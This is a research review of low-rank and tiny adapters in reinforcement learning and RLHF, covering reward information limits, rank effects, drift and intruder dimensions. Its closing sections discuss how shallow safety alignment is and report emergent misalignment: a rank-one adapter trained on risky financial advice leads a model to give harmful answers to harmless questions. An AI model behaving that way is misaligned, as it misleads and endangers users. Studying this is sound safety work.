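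Morris and colleagues argue that RL does better than SFT at this size because a reward carries at most one bit per answer, all of it relevant, whereas SFT has to absorb every detail of the example answers. But the rewards from three passes over 7,500 problems, with four answers each, could still supply up to 90,000 bits, more than 400 times the adapter's capacity. Unlike RL, SFT also used answers that the model had not written, so a fairer test would include SFT on the model's own correct answers.

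### Later tests

Zhu, Alur and Kang (July 2026) showed in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that detailed feedback can work well with TinyLoRA. They trained a teacher from Qwen3.5-4B using RL and an ordinary LoRA adapter, then used on-policy distillation to train a TinyLoRA student from the same starting model, with feedback on every token. On math, the student earned about 10% more reward than a TinyLoRA model trained directly with RL for the same number of steps. The amount of feedback therefore does not explain why SFT did badly with tiny adapters. The source of the answers is a more likely reason.

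After training, they rounded each adapter value to one of five levels, or about 2.3 bits each. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy in math, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Some tasks had strict rules for formatting answers, and part of the improvement may have come from learning those rules.

The small adapters also let them turn the kind of bound that Aghajanyan and colleagues derived into an actual guarantee. If an adapter takes C bits to store and is trained on m problems, then with 95% confidence its accuracy on new problems of the same kind is at least its training accuracy minus a penalty that grows roughly as √(C/m). In all four areas, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracy but above the untrained model's. The size of the penalty implies that the adapters took up a few thousand bits, which is much more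 than 208 but less than a kilobyte.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues published the best independent test of TinyLoRA with RL in *How Low Can You Go* (October 2026). They trained ten models, using eight seeds for adapters with four or fewer parameters and three for larger ones, and tested each model the same way before and after training. All the matrices in a model shared one v. The table shows gains on MATH-500 from GRPO, averaged over four sampled answers per problem.

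| Model | 4 parameters | 256 parameters | LoRA, rank 32 (about 81 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | +6.9 | +16.9 | +28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +8.5 | +21.7 | +30.4 |

Tiny adapters therefore produce real gains in some models. Four parameters recovered about a quarter of LoRA's gain, and 256 recovered 59% and 71%. But on the Instruct models, Kulkarni and colleagues could not distinguish the gains from noise, and even LoRA added only 2.9 points to the 7-billion-weight version. Morris and colleagues reported their headline result on that same model, so most of the apparent 15-point gain probably came from a low baseline. The two setups differed, however, because Kulkarni and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens and trained this model on harder problems than those in GSM8K.

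Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models gained at most 1.9 points with four or fewer trained parameters. They had plenty of room to improve, since Zeng and colleagues had used full RL to raise Llama 3.1 8B from 39.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K. The training data may partly explain the small gains. Kulkarni and colleagues trained all their 7- and 8-billion-weight models on the hardest problems, and Zeng and colleagues had found that RL fails when problems are too hard for the base model.

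Kulkarni and colleagues also replaced GRPO with Bayesian optimization, which needs no gradients. It tries different values of v, fits a statistical model to the scores and uses that model to choose the next values. With two parameters, it raised the Qwen2.5-7B base model's MATH-500 score by 7.1 points, compared with 2.2 for GRPO in the same random subspaces. This is direct evidence that the optimizer affects how many parameters seem necessary. For this model, the advantage disappeared at eight parameters, and GRPO did better at 256.

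These gains also count against a strict reading of the three-gate theory, because RL improved both Qwen models even though TinyLoRA changes each matrix only in its two leading principal directions. TinyLoRA trains very few parameters and takes very small steps, so its success fits the earlier suggestion that PiSSA collapsed because its steps were too large.

Getting the full gain may take several tiny adapters in sequence rather than one. *BoostLoRA* (2026) combines a series of them and reports 89.1% on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 87.2% for the best single TinyLoRA adapter and 87.0% for full training. Each adapter stays small, but the total information in the update grows with every one added. Krishnamachari's *TinyLoRA Public Research Pack* provides code for repeating the original 13-parameter experiment with a simplified form of GRPO, but no accuracy figures.

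## Low-rank adapters in RLHF and reasoning RL

Ordinary LoRA adapters have millions of trainable parameters, far more than TinyLoRA. Researchers first combined LoRA with RL to save memory, well before anyone had measured the sparsity or rank of RL updates.

### Early experiments with RLHF

RLHF with PPO usually keeps four large models in memory: the model being trained, a value network that predicts its rewards, the reward model, and a frozen reference copy for the KL penalty. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) cut the hardware from eight A100 GPUs to two by training only LoRA adapters. They started from an SFT version of LLaMA 7B, added rank-8 adapters to the four attention matrices in each layer, and ran PPO for about ten hours. They count 16.7 million trainable parameters, or 0.2% of the model.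 Rank-8 adapters for a single LLaMA 7B have only 8.4 million, so the count probably includes a second set for the value network.

AI judges compared the models' answers to 805 instructions with answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Sun and colleagues also had the models write short biographies and measured the share of individual facts that were correct.

| Model | Win rate | Correct facts | Tokens per biography |
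|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 37.0% | 39.7% | 121 |
| PPO, all weights (public checkpoint) | 46.7% | 34.5% | 248 |
| PPO, LoRA, same KL penalty | 47.5% | 39.4% | 171 |
| PPO, LoRA, no KL penalty | 48.2% | 38.4% | 218 |

The sampling error on these win rates is nearly 2 points, so the three PPO models are about equal. The comparison also slightly favors LoRA, because its runs lasted 100 steps and the public checkpoint was trained for the equivalent of 40. Sun and colleagues did not have the hardware for a full fine-tuning run of their own.

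They suggest that LoRA acts as a regularizer, keeping the model close to its starting point, because removing the KL penalty did no harm. But the model did drift without the penalty, and by step 180 its KL divergence from the reference model was about six times as large as with the standard penalty. The win rate stayed between 47% and 49%, so the drift was apparently harmless on this test. Showing that LoRA was the reason would take a full fine-tuning run without the penalty. The biographies are somewhat better evidence that LoRA acts as a regularizer, since full PPO lost 5 points of accuracy and LoRA lost about 1, even when the LoRA model wrote almost as much.

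In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google tested LoRA on a wider range of tasks. They used it for both the reward model and the RL stage, again only on attention matrices, with less than 0.2% of the weights trainable. The first five rows below are for PaLM 2 S, and a larger PaLM 2 model judged its answers. The last row gives the change in Gemini Pro's accuracy relative to SFT.

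| Task | SFT | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 16 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 75.5% | 98.2% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Helpful answers | 50% | 57.9% | 61.3% | 63.0% |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 50% | 85% | 86.5% | 87% |
| Summarizing chat messages | 50% | 73.1% | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| Operating a phone interface | 77.7% | 77.7% | 86.4% | 81.6% |
| Questions about images | 0 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +5.5 |

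Rank 16 comes close to full training on every text task, but rank 1 does not. It recovered about 60% of the gain in helpfulness and none of the gain on the phone task. For images, even rank 32 reached only +3.9. Sidahmed and colleagues describe LoRA as "marginally" worse for the smallest PaLM 2 model, but on Reddit summaries that model won 31.7% of comparisons with LoRA and 48.4% with full training. (The 31.7% also appears as its score on chat messages, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

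LoRA saved less memory and time in RL than in reward model training. It cut peak memory by 20% to 26% in RL and by 26% to 57% in reward model training. RL ran 1.05 to 1.3 times as fast, and reward model training ran 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast. An RL step spends much of its time generating and scoring answers, which LoRA does not speed up.

### Equal reward at rank one

Neither study searched for the best learning rate at each rank. Thinking Machines did in 2025, because a learning rate that suits one method can make another look bad. In their SFT experiments, they compared ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning and swept the learning rate in every condition.

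For RL, "LoRA Without Regret" trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and MATH, rewarding only correct answers. It avoided Qwen models because their pretraining data had already improved their math, which makes it hard to see what RL adds. Like GRPO, its algorithm scored each answer relative to others for the same problem. At its best learning rate, a rank-1 adapter reached the same peak reward as full fine-tuning, within the noise of RL.

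They repeated the test with Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset. The learning curves for different adapter ranks and for full fine-tuning were almost identical, and the models scored similarly on AIME 2024 and 2025. With both low-rank and full fine-tuning, answers grew longer and began to include checking and backtracking.

LoRA needed a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning in both SFT and RL. Thinking Machines fitted a formula to SFT sweeps of 14 Llama and Qwen models and got a ratio of 9.8, regardless of model size. They have no good explanation for this ratio. A simple derivation gives a ratio of the model's hidden size divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a hidden size of 4,096 and their α of 32.

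The researchers can partly explain why the best learning rate hardly depends on rank. The product BA is a sum of r rank-one matrices, one for each column of B and matching row of A. These matrices all start from the same random distribution, so the expected first update is the same for each. Multiplying the sum by α/r gives α times their average, so the expected first update to the scaled sum does not depend on r. In their runs, the early learning curves for different ranks were so similar that the researchers suspected a bug.

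Which matrices had adapters mattered more than the adapters' rank. The MLP layers, which process each token separately, hold most of a model's weights. In SFT on Llama 3.1 8B, adapters on the MLP layers alone did as well as adapters everywhere. Adapters on the attention layers alone did clearly worse, even with a similar number of parameters (250 million at rank 256, against 240 million for MLP adapters at rank 128). The same was true in RL on MATH. Both RLHF studies had put adapters only on attention matrices, so they may have underestimated LoRA.

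Hugging Face repeated Thinking Machines' rank-one RL experiment on SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. Over 500 steps, the training reward for rank-1 LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ followed that of full fine-tuning at 10⁻⁶, and LoRA used much less memory. The check is useful, but it covers only one model and the reward during training.

LoRA also takes less computation than full training. For an N × N matrix, full training takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back, and N² to compute the weight gradient. LoRA replaces the last N² with much smaller operations, for a total of 2N² + 6Nr at rank r. With N = 4096, that is 67% of the multiplications in full training at rank 1 and 79% at rank 256.

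### How many bits a reward carries

Thinking Machines expected the result at rank 1 because rewards carry little information. In SFT, every token of an example answer can teach the model something. In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, a whole answer yields at most one bit, even if it is thousands of tokens long. Their run on MATH used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each:

10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits.

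A rank-one adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, almost ten times that number. Earlier research found that language models can store about two bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on 5.3 million answers and, at a maximum of one bit per answer, learned at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results.

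The formal version treats training as a noisy channel that reveals something about an unknown reward function R. The gradient from one answer τ is

G = S · Adv, with S = ∇ log P(τ),

where Adv, the advantage, measures how much better the answer's reward was than expected. Given the current model and the training so far, S depends only on the answer and not on how it was graded. Everything G reveals about R must therefore come through the single number Adv:

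I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv).

Here I is the information that G gives about R, and H is the entropy of the advantage, which is the average number of bits needed to record it.

A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information per answer, and it carries the full bit only when the model solves the problem half the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, the grade carries about 0.47 bits, and if the model is always right or always wrong, the grade carries no information. Other kinds of training can provide more than one bit per answer. The reward models used in RLHF give scores that can distinguish more than two levels of quality. PRIME and on-policy distillation also give feedback within each answer. Thinking Machines limit their claim to policy-gradient methods with one reward at the end of each answer.

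The argument also does not imply that full training will change the weights in a simple way. It limits how much information an update can carry about the reward function, but S has one entry for each weight and depends on every token the model sampled. Full training adds all of S to the weights, including the noise, so a few bits of reward can produce an update of nearly full rank.

Enough capacity does not guarantee that an adapter will learn. A good solution has to be among the changes the adapter can make, and the optimizer has to find it. Although attention adapters for Llama 3.1 8B have about 850,000 parameters even at rank 1, more than twice the 320,000 bits available, attention-only LoRA still did worse in Thinking Machines' experiments on MATH. The information argument makes the success of rank 1 unsurprising, but experiments are needed to determine when rank 1 is enough.

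### Later tests on small reasoning models

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) had found a few months earlier, in *Tina*, that LoRA worked well in reasoning RL. They used LoRA to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, following the training setups of five public models whose developers had trained all the weights. The scores are averages over six math and science benchmarks, on which the model scored 41.2% before this training.

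| Setup | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| STILL-3 | 44.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepScaleR | 48.7% | 48.4% |
| Open-RS1 | 44.5% | 48.6% |
| Open-RS2 | 41.6% | 50.6% |
| Open-RS3 | 46.1% | 49.5% |

The researchers estimate that training and evaluating the best model would cost about $9 at commercial cloud prices. LoRA appears to do better than full training in four of the five cases, but the researchers tested several checkpoints from each LoRA run and reported the best one on these same benchmarks, while each fully trained model had one checkpoint. Three of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so the error on each average is about 2 points. The results support the claim that LoRA can match full training, but they don't show that LoRA is better. Changing the rank from 4 to 64 moved the average by no more than 2 points, in no consistent direction.

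The researchers suggest that LoRA quickly teaches the model the reasoning format that RL rewards, without changing its knowledge. Consistent with this, the best checkpoint in most runs came around when answer length and the format reward became unstable. This timing does not show that LoRA differs from full training in this respect.

*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* reached a less favorable conclusion from the same starting model. Its researchers trained on 17,400 math problems for 1,024 steps and tested the models on six math benchmarks. The paper's averages are about 6 points higher than the plain means of the six listed scores for these trained models and about 4 points higher for the untrained one, so the table gives both the paper's averages and the plain means.

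| Training | Average in the paper | Mean of the six listed scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.3 | 36.3 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| All weights | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 46.6 | 40.6 |

DoRA is a variant of LoRA that trains the length and direction of each column of a weight matrix separately. The researchers conclude that RL needs a minimum number of trainable parameters and that developers should stop using standard LoRA. By either average, rank 1 gained nothing. (They list the rank-1 adapter as 0.0015% of the model's weights. It should be about 0.05%, since the rank-32 adapter is 1.55%.)

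However, full training improved the plain mean by only 2.2 points, so any loss from using a low rank is hard to measure. All the methods in the main comparison also shared a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The LoRA sweep covered only that learning rate and lower ones, so it did not test whether LoRA would do better at a higher one. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the gap between LoRA and DoRA almost vanished, at 54.8 and 55.0. Together, these results are weak evidence of a minimum rank, although they do show that rank 1 can fail under a standard recipe.

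### High ranks that fail to learn

Kazakov and Javat (2026) found in *Structure Over Scale* that a higher rank was disastrous in one setup, so capacity is not all that matters. They trained the base version of Qwen3 8B, with no SFT, using GRPO for one pass through 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems, with eight answers per problem. They kept α at 32 and the peak learning rate at 10⁻⁵ for every rank.

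| LoRA rank | 64 answers per step (674 steps) | 128 per step (337 steps) | 256 per step (168 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3% | | |
| 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| 32 | 77.3% | | |
| 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| 128 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

A second seed gave nearly the same results for ranks 64 and 256. Sampling 16 answers per problem instead of eight raised the rank 256 score only to 6.6%. Most of the scores are multiples of 1/256, so each probably comes from 256 answers, and the scores between 73% and 79% would then have a standard error of 2.5 to 3 points. The differences among ranks 1 to 32 are therefore mostly noise, but the failure at ranks 128 and 256 is too large to be noise.

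Kazakov and Javat call the failure "rank collapse". At the largest batch size, where they show the training curves, the high-rank models never started to learn, so "collapse" is misleading for those runs. The pattern in the table looks like slow learning. Rank 64 succeeded with 674 steps and failed with 337, and even rank 8 did badly with 168. If higher ranks take longer to start learning under this recipe, ranks 128 and 256 may have run out of steps. Kazakov and Javat reject this explanation because the low-rank runs improved steadily with few steps while the high-rank ones stayed flat. But RL rewards can stay flat for a long time before they rise, because a model that almost never succeeds gets little information about how to succeed. At an accuracy of 3%, a group of eight answers contains a correct one only 22% of the time.

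Instability could also explain the failure. Every method Kazakov and Javat tried failed with a constant learning rate, so their recipe may be close to the highest learning rate it can tolerate. Training rank 256 for longer and at several learning rates would help separate the two explanations. Kazakov and Javat acknowledge that tuning could move the boundary, and Thinking Machines saw no such failure with the same base model when it tuned the learning rate for each rank. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, a model with openly documented training, also stayed below 4% on these problems with every adapter tested, so runs in this setup can fail for reasons other than high rank.

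The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Structure Over Scale* claims that "structured" adapters, such as DoRA, consistently outperform both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The November paper withdraws that claim. Over three seeds, full fine-tuning averaged 73.2%, DoRA 74.4% and QuanTA, an adapter built from a network of small tensors, 75.1%. Each method's scores varied by more than 10 points across seeds, so the three are indistinguishable. QuanTA did perform much better with few training steps, reaching 65.8% after 168 steps.

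### Drift from the starting model

In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) more directly tested Sun and colleagues' idea that LoRA keeps a model close to its starting point. They trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion weights on GSM8K for 300 steps, at ranks from 4 to 128. The KL divergence from the starting model grew with rank in all three, and was about ten times as large at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below. Accuracy hardly changed with rank. Without a KL penalty, Qwen scored 76.0% on GSM8K at rank 4 and 77.6% at rank 128.

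They also used Gemma to run the comparison that Sun and colleagues lacked the resources to run. Full fine-tuning ended with a reward of 3.0 with a KL penalty and zero without one. A rank-16 adapter ended just below 4.0 in both cases, and its KL divergence stayed about ten times lower than that of full fine-tuning.

These results come from one seed, and they are harder to interpret because both methods used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶. For full fine-tuning, that is near the limit above which Miahi and Belilovsky's runs became unstable. For LoRA, it is probably far too low, if the best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, as is usual. Small steps keep a model close to its starting point whatever the rank of the update. Comparing the methods at learning rates that give equal reward would show whether low rank has any additional effect.

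Rottman and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the KL divergence that rises with rank. Rank enters it through the factor

(2√r + √d + √k)²,

where d and k are the dimensions of the weight matrix. For a 2048 × 2048 matrix, going from rank 4 to rank 128 increases this factor by about 43%. The limit also contains an exponential of the factor, so it can grow faster, but it is only a ceiling and the real divergence need not follow it. The proof covers a single layer with plain gradient descent, and assumes that both adapter matrices start out random, whereas LoRA normally starts B at zero. Rottman and colleagues offer it as intuition, which seems right. The measured growth with rank is the stronger result.

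### Where low rank falls short

SFT can exceed the capacity of a small adapter. In Thinking Machines' runs on instruction and reasoning data, high-rank LoRA followed full fine-tuning closely, while lower ranks fell behind after a number of steps that depended on the rank. Their figures give a rough estimate of when this should happen. Language models typically have a loss of about one bit per token, so memorizing a dataset takes up to one bit per token. A rank-one adapter that can store 6 million bits would fill up after about 6 million tokens, or 6,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. Learning general patterns takes less capacity than memorizing, so in practice the adapter should take more data to fill.

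An adapter that has reached its limit continues to learn, but less efficiently. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at teaching models programming and math, but preserved more of what they could do before. Biderman and colleagues consider it trivial that a model that changes less will forget less, so they compare the two methods on both learning and forgetting to test whether LoRA forgets less for the same amount of learning (this section was reprinted by HackerNoon as *Does LoRA Fine-Tuning Help AI Models Forget Less?*).

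In Thinking Machines' experiments on 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's loss rose faster than full fine-tuning's as the batch size grew. Raising the rank did not help, so the cause is probably not a lack of capacity. They suspect that the product of two matrices is harder to optimize than a single matrix. This may matter little in practice, since both methods worked best with small batches.

LoRA may also do worse than full fine-tuning on some RL tasks. Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3 8B on logic puzzles, and rank-8 LoRA solved 11.8% of the test puzzles, compared with 19.1% for full fine-tuning. They ran only one seed and did not tune each method separately. Most of the evidence that low ranks are enough in reasoning RL comes from math problems.

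### Different routes to similar scores

LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce models that score equally well but have different weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared the SVD of weight matrices after both kinds of training in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. LoRA introduced singular directions with large singular values that had no counterpart in the pretrained matrix. They call these intruder dimensions, and did not find them after full fine-tuning.

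A low-rank update can easily create such a direction because its norm is concentrated in a few directions. For example, a random 4096 × 4096 matrix with entries of about 0.02 has a largest singular value of about 2.6. A rank-one update with a Frobenius norm of 3, about 4% of the matrix's own, would become the leading direction. A random full-rank update with the same norm would have a largest singular value of only about 0.09, so no new direction would stand out.

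Intruder dimensions seem to cause much of the forgetting that does happen with LoRA. When Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the intruders' singular values after training, the models predicted pretraining text significantly better and lost very little on the new task. Intruders also built up when they trained a model on several tasks in turn, and such models tended to do worse. RL may be less prone to creating intruders. If an RL adapter changed the matrix in the example by only 0.1% of its norm, a typical size for full RL updates, the largest singular value of the change could not exceed 0.08, which is too small to create a new leading direction.

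Full fine-tuning does not appear to reach the same low-rank solutions as LoRA. Biderman and colleagues report that full fine-tuning on code and math does not produce low-rank changes. In Kazakov and Javat's RL runs, full fine-tuning also spread its update over more directions than LoRA did, yet rank-1 LoRA scored 79.3% and full fine-tuning 77.3% with the same seed. Ye and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter that was almost unrelated to the leading component of the update from full training.

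These results fit the earlier point that ordinary training does not favor low-rank updates. A rank-one solution can exist, and training an adapter can reach it, even though full fine-tuning reaches a different solution.

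## What small updates do and do not imply about the depth of alignment

If post-training changes few weights, or changes them only slightly, this may seem to show that alignment is a thin layer over an unaltered pretrained model and that a little further training will remove it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that alignment methods "do not truly penetrate the model representations". In the related superficial alignment hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues (2023) propose that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it which format to use with people. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) list three arguments that researchers have made for the hypothesis: a few examples can be enough to adapt a model, so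 can a few trainable parameters, and sometimes a good prompt works without any training.

The word "depth" has at least four meanings here.

| Meaning of depth | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Weight change | How many weights changed, how far they moved, and the rank of the update |
| Output change | How far the probabilities of the next token moved |
| Reach | How far into an answer those probabilities still differ from the pretrained model's |
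| Resistance | How much further training it takes to remove the behavior |

Only resistance to removal directly measures how easily alignment is lost. Small weight changes are evidence that it is easily lost only if they can be shown to mean low resistance.

### Small weight changes and large changes in behavior

Alignment training changes few weights in some cases but not all. In Tulu 3 8B, DPO left most of the weights unchanged, but the earlier SFT stage changed nearly all of them, and SFT is usually where a model learns to follow instructions and learns much of when to refuse. The sparsity of RL updates also depends on the number format. It disappeared when Shenfeld and colleagues trained in 32 bits.

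Even a very simple update can affect everything a layer computes. A rank-one update changes the layer's output from Wx to

h = Wx + σ(v·x)u.

A rank-one update adds a matrix uvᵀ to the weight matrix W. If u has no zeros, the update changes every number in the output for any input x that is not perpendicular to v, so every later layer receives different inputs. Suppose W is a 4096 × 4096 matrix with random entries of about 0.02, and the update's Frobenius norm is 0.1% of W's, a typical size for RL. For a random input, the output changes by about 0.1%, whether the update has rank one or is spread over all directions. For an input that points along v, the rank-one update changes the output by 6.4%, 64 times as much.

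An update can also change the effect of weights it leaves untouched. Suppose part of a network computes 10 × max(0, x − b), with b = 1. When x is 1, the output is 0. If training lowers b to 0.9, the output becomes 1, although the weight of 10 has not changed. Conversely, Zhu and colleagues changed a great many weights by rotating those inside attention heads, and the model's outputs stayed the same.

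Shiromani's curvature measurements allow a rough comparison of real updates. The SFT updates were about 150 times as large as the RL updates. If both had the same curvature, SFT would cause about 22,500 (150²) times as much KL divergence as RL. But the RL updates had much higher curvature, with a typical leverage of around 400, compared with 5.5 for SFT, which cuts the ratio to about 300. The approximation is meant for small steps and may be poor for SFT. Still, update size alone would greatly understate how much RL changed the model's outputs relative to SFT.

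The number of changed weights is also a poor guide to how much a model learned. BitDelta compressed updates to one bit per weight, or 3 billion bits for a model with 3 billion weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the training data can be far smaller. Their largest dataset compresses to about 30 million bits, less than 4 megabytes. Anyone with the pretrained model, the data and the training code could recreate the fine-tuned model, so even an update that changes every weight need not contain more information than the data and code do.

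They define the complexity of a task, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches a target score δ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }.

The program can contain a compressed prompt, training examples or an adapter. No method can calculate the length of the shortest program that works, but any working program gives an upper limit. Without adaptation, the pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the pretrained OLMo 3 32B to 72.2%.

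Post-training made good scores much easier to reach. The pretrained OLMo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits did little to improve the score. OLMo's developers had included GSM8K training data in post-training, which may explain part of this. These results support the superficial alignment hypothesis in the sense that adapting a pretrained model can take very little information. The tasks were math, translation and following instructions, so the results do not show how much information safety requires, or how easily further training would remove it.

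### Teaching refusal with a rank-one adapter

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested more directly how small an update can be and still make a model refuse harmful requests. They took three reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by distillation, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, and trained each on harmful requests paired with refusals, using either full SFT for five passes through the data or LoRA for ten. They then tested the models on StrongREJECT, a set of 310 requests that a model should refuse, and used another model to judge the answers.

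Rank-one adapters on the MLP layers made the models about as safe as full SFT did and lowered their math, science and coding scores much less. In the 14-billion-parameter model, Xue and Mirzasoleiman could restrict the adapters further, to one of the three MLP matrices in 16 of the 48 layers. Adapters in the middle layers did almost as well as adapters in every layer, and adapters in early or late layers did worse.

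Full SFT produced updates with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman consider this high, which is true relative to a rank of one, but a random 5120 × 5120 matrix has a stable rank of about 1,280, so the updates were fairly concentrated. As in reasoning RL, a rank-one solution existed, but full training found a different one.

They think full SFT harms reasoning because it changes many directions that have nothing to do with safety. In their mathematical model, a linear network first learns an old task and then a new one. If the new task needs a change with stable rank d_new, an adapter of rank r has an error of at least

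C(1 − r/d_new)

on the new task, where C is a constant. Once the rank is high enough for the new task, any excess rank Δ can add an error of up to about CΔ/d_old on the old task, where d_old is the stable rank of the old task's solution. LoRA should therefore work best when the new task is simple and the old one is complex. In line with this, LoRA did not give a good trade-off when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to refuse and tested whether it could still follow instructions. However, this model is also much smaller and had not been trained for reasoning, so the experiment does not isolate the complexity of the old task.

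The rank-one adapter may also have disturbed reasoning less because it moved the weights less than full SFT did, whatever its rank. Comparing the two at equal norm would help separate the effect of rank from the effect of size.

These experiments are good evidence that a model can learn to refuse plainly harmful requests through a rank-one change, but they cover only part of what developers mean by safety. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. StrongREJECT also contains only requests that a model should refuse, so it cannot detect whether a model has started refusing harmless questions on sensitive topics. The experiments also did not measure how much training it would take to remove the refusals, and the argument about shallow alignment depends on that measurement.

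### Whether safety has its own directions

If alignment were a separate layer, it might occupy its own directions in weight space. Developers could then protect those directions during later training and let the others change. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory similarly assumes that the old and new tasks use perpendicular input directions.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each matrix, they subtracted the pretrained weights from the aligned model's weights and took the SVD of the difference. They then trained the aligned model on a mixture of math problems and harmful examples, which gave a second update, Δ. Finally, they kept only the part of Δ that lay in the k leading directions of the alignment update:

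Δ′ = UₖUₖᵀΔ,

where the columns of Uₖ are those directions. As a control, they did the same with random directions. If the leading directions were specific to safety, keeping them should have affected harmfulness much more than math.

The table shows the results with half the directions kept. Math is the score on GSM8K, and harmfulness is an AI judge's average rating on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Measure | Before the mixed training | Random half | Leading half | Whole update |
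|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Math | 47% | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Math | 61% | 64% | 65% | 73% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.69 | 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Math | 74% | 75% | 75% | 81% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.96 |

Ponkshe and colleagues found that the leading directions of the alignment update made the harmful part of the training more effective in all three models, and the math part more effective in two. The same happened when they trained on only useful or only harmful data, and when they used DPO for the safety training. They conclude that any update in these directions has a large effect and that the directions are not reserved for safety.

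The last column is less reliable. Keeping a random 99% of the directions in the 7-billion-weight model gave a harmfulness score of 1.63. Removing a random 1% of directions should remove about 1% of the update, yet it undid half the rise in harmfulness. The rebuilt models probably differed from the original in some other way, as may also have happened when Cai and colleagues truncated an SFT update. Comparing the leading half with the random half avoids this problem.

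A second test measured how much the leading directions of different updates overlapped. The updates from useful and harmful training overlapped more with each other than the harmful update did with the alignment update. This is weaker evidence, because the useful and harmful runs began from the same aligned model and probably used similar settings, while the alignment update came from a different company's training pipeline.

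Neither test rules out a single important direction. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that one direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions that account for most of the variation, so their comparison could miss a direction that controls refusal but accounts for very little of the variation.

Safety training changes the model along some of the same directions as general learning, which counts against the view that safety is a separate layer on top of the pretrained model. But it also means that ordinary training for some other purpose could disturb safety.

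### Rank-one adapters and broad misalignment

Rank-one updates can also make a model's behavior much worse. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow examples of bad behavior, such as insecure code, also behaves badly in other areas. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025, and Turner and colleagues then produced it with a single rank-one adapter.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-one experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using examples of risky financial advice. During training they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. They counted an answer as misaligned if an AI judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned answers jumped soon after training began, both with the single adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

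A low-rank update can therefore have broad effects. However, Rao and colleagues gave the adapter a large scaling factor, so the low-rank update was not necessarily a small change in the weights. The model's StrongREJECT scores showed no strong sign of misalignment, which suggests that it still refused most harmful requests even though it gave harmful answers to harmless questions. Training can evidently damage a model's good conduct while leaving its refusals mostly intact.

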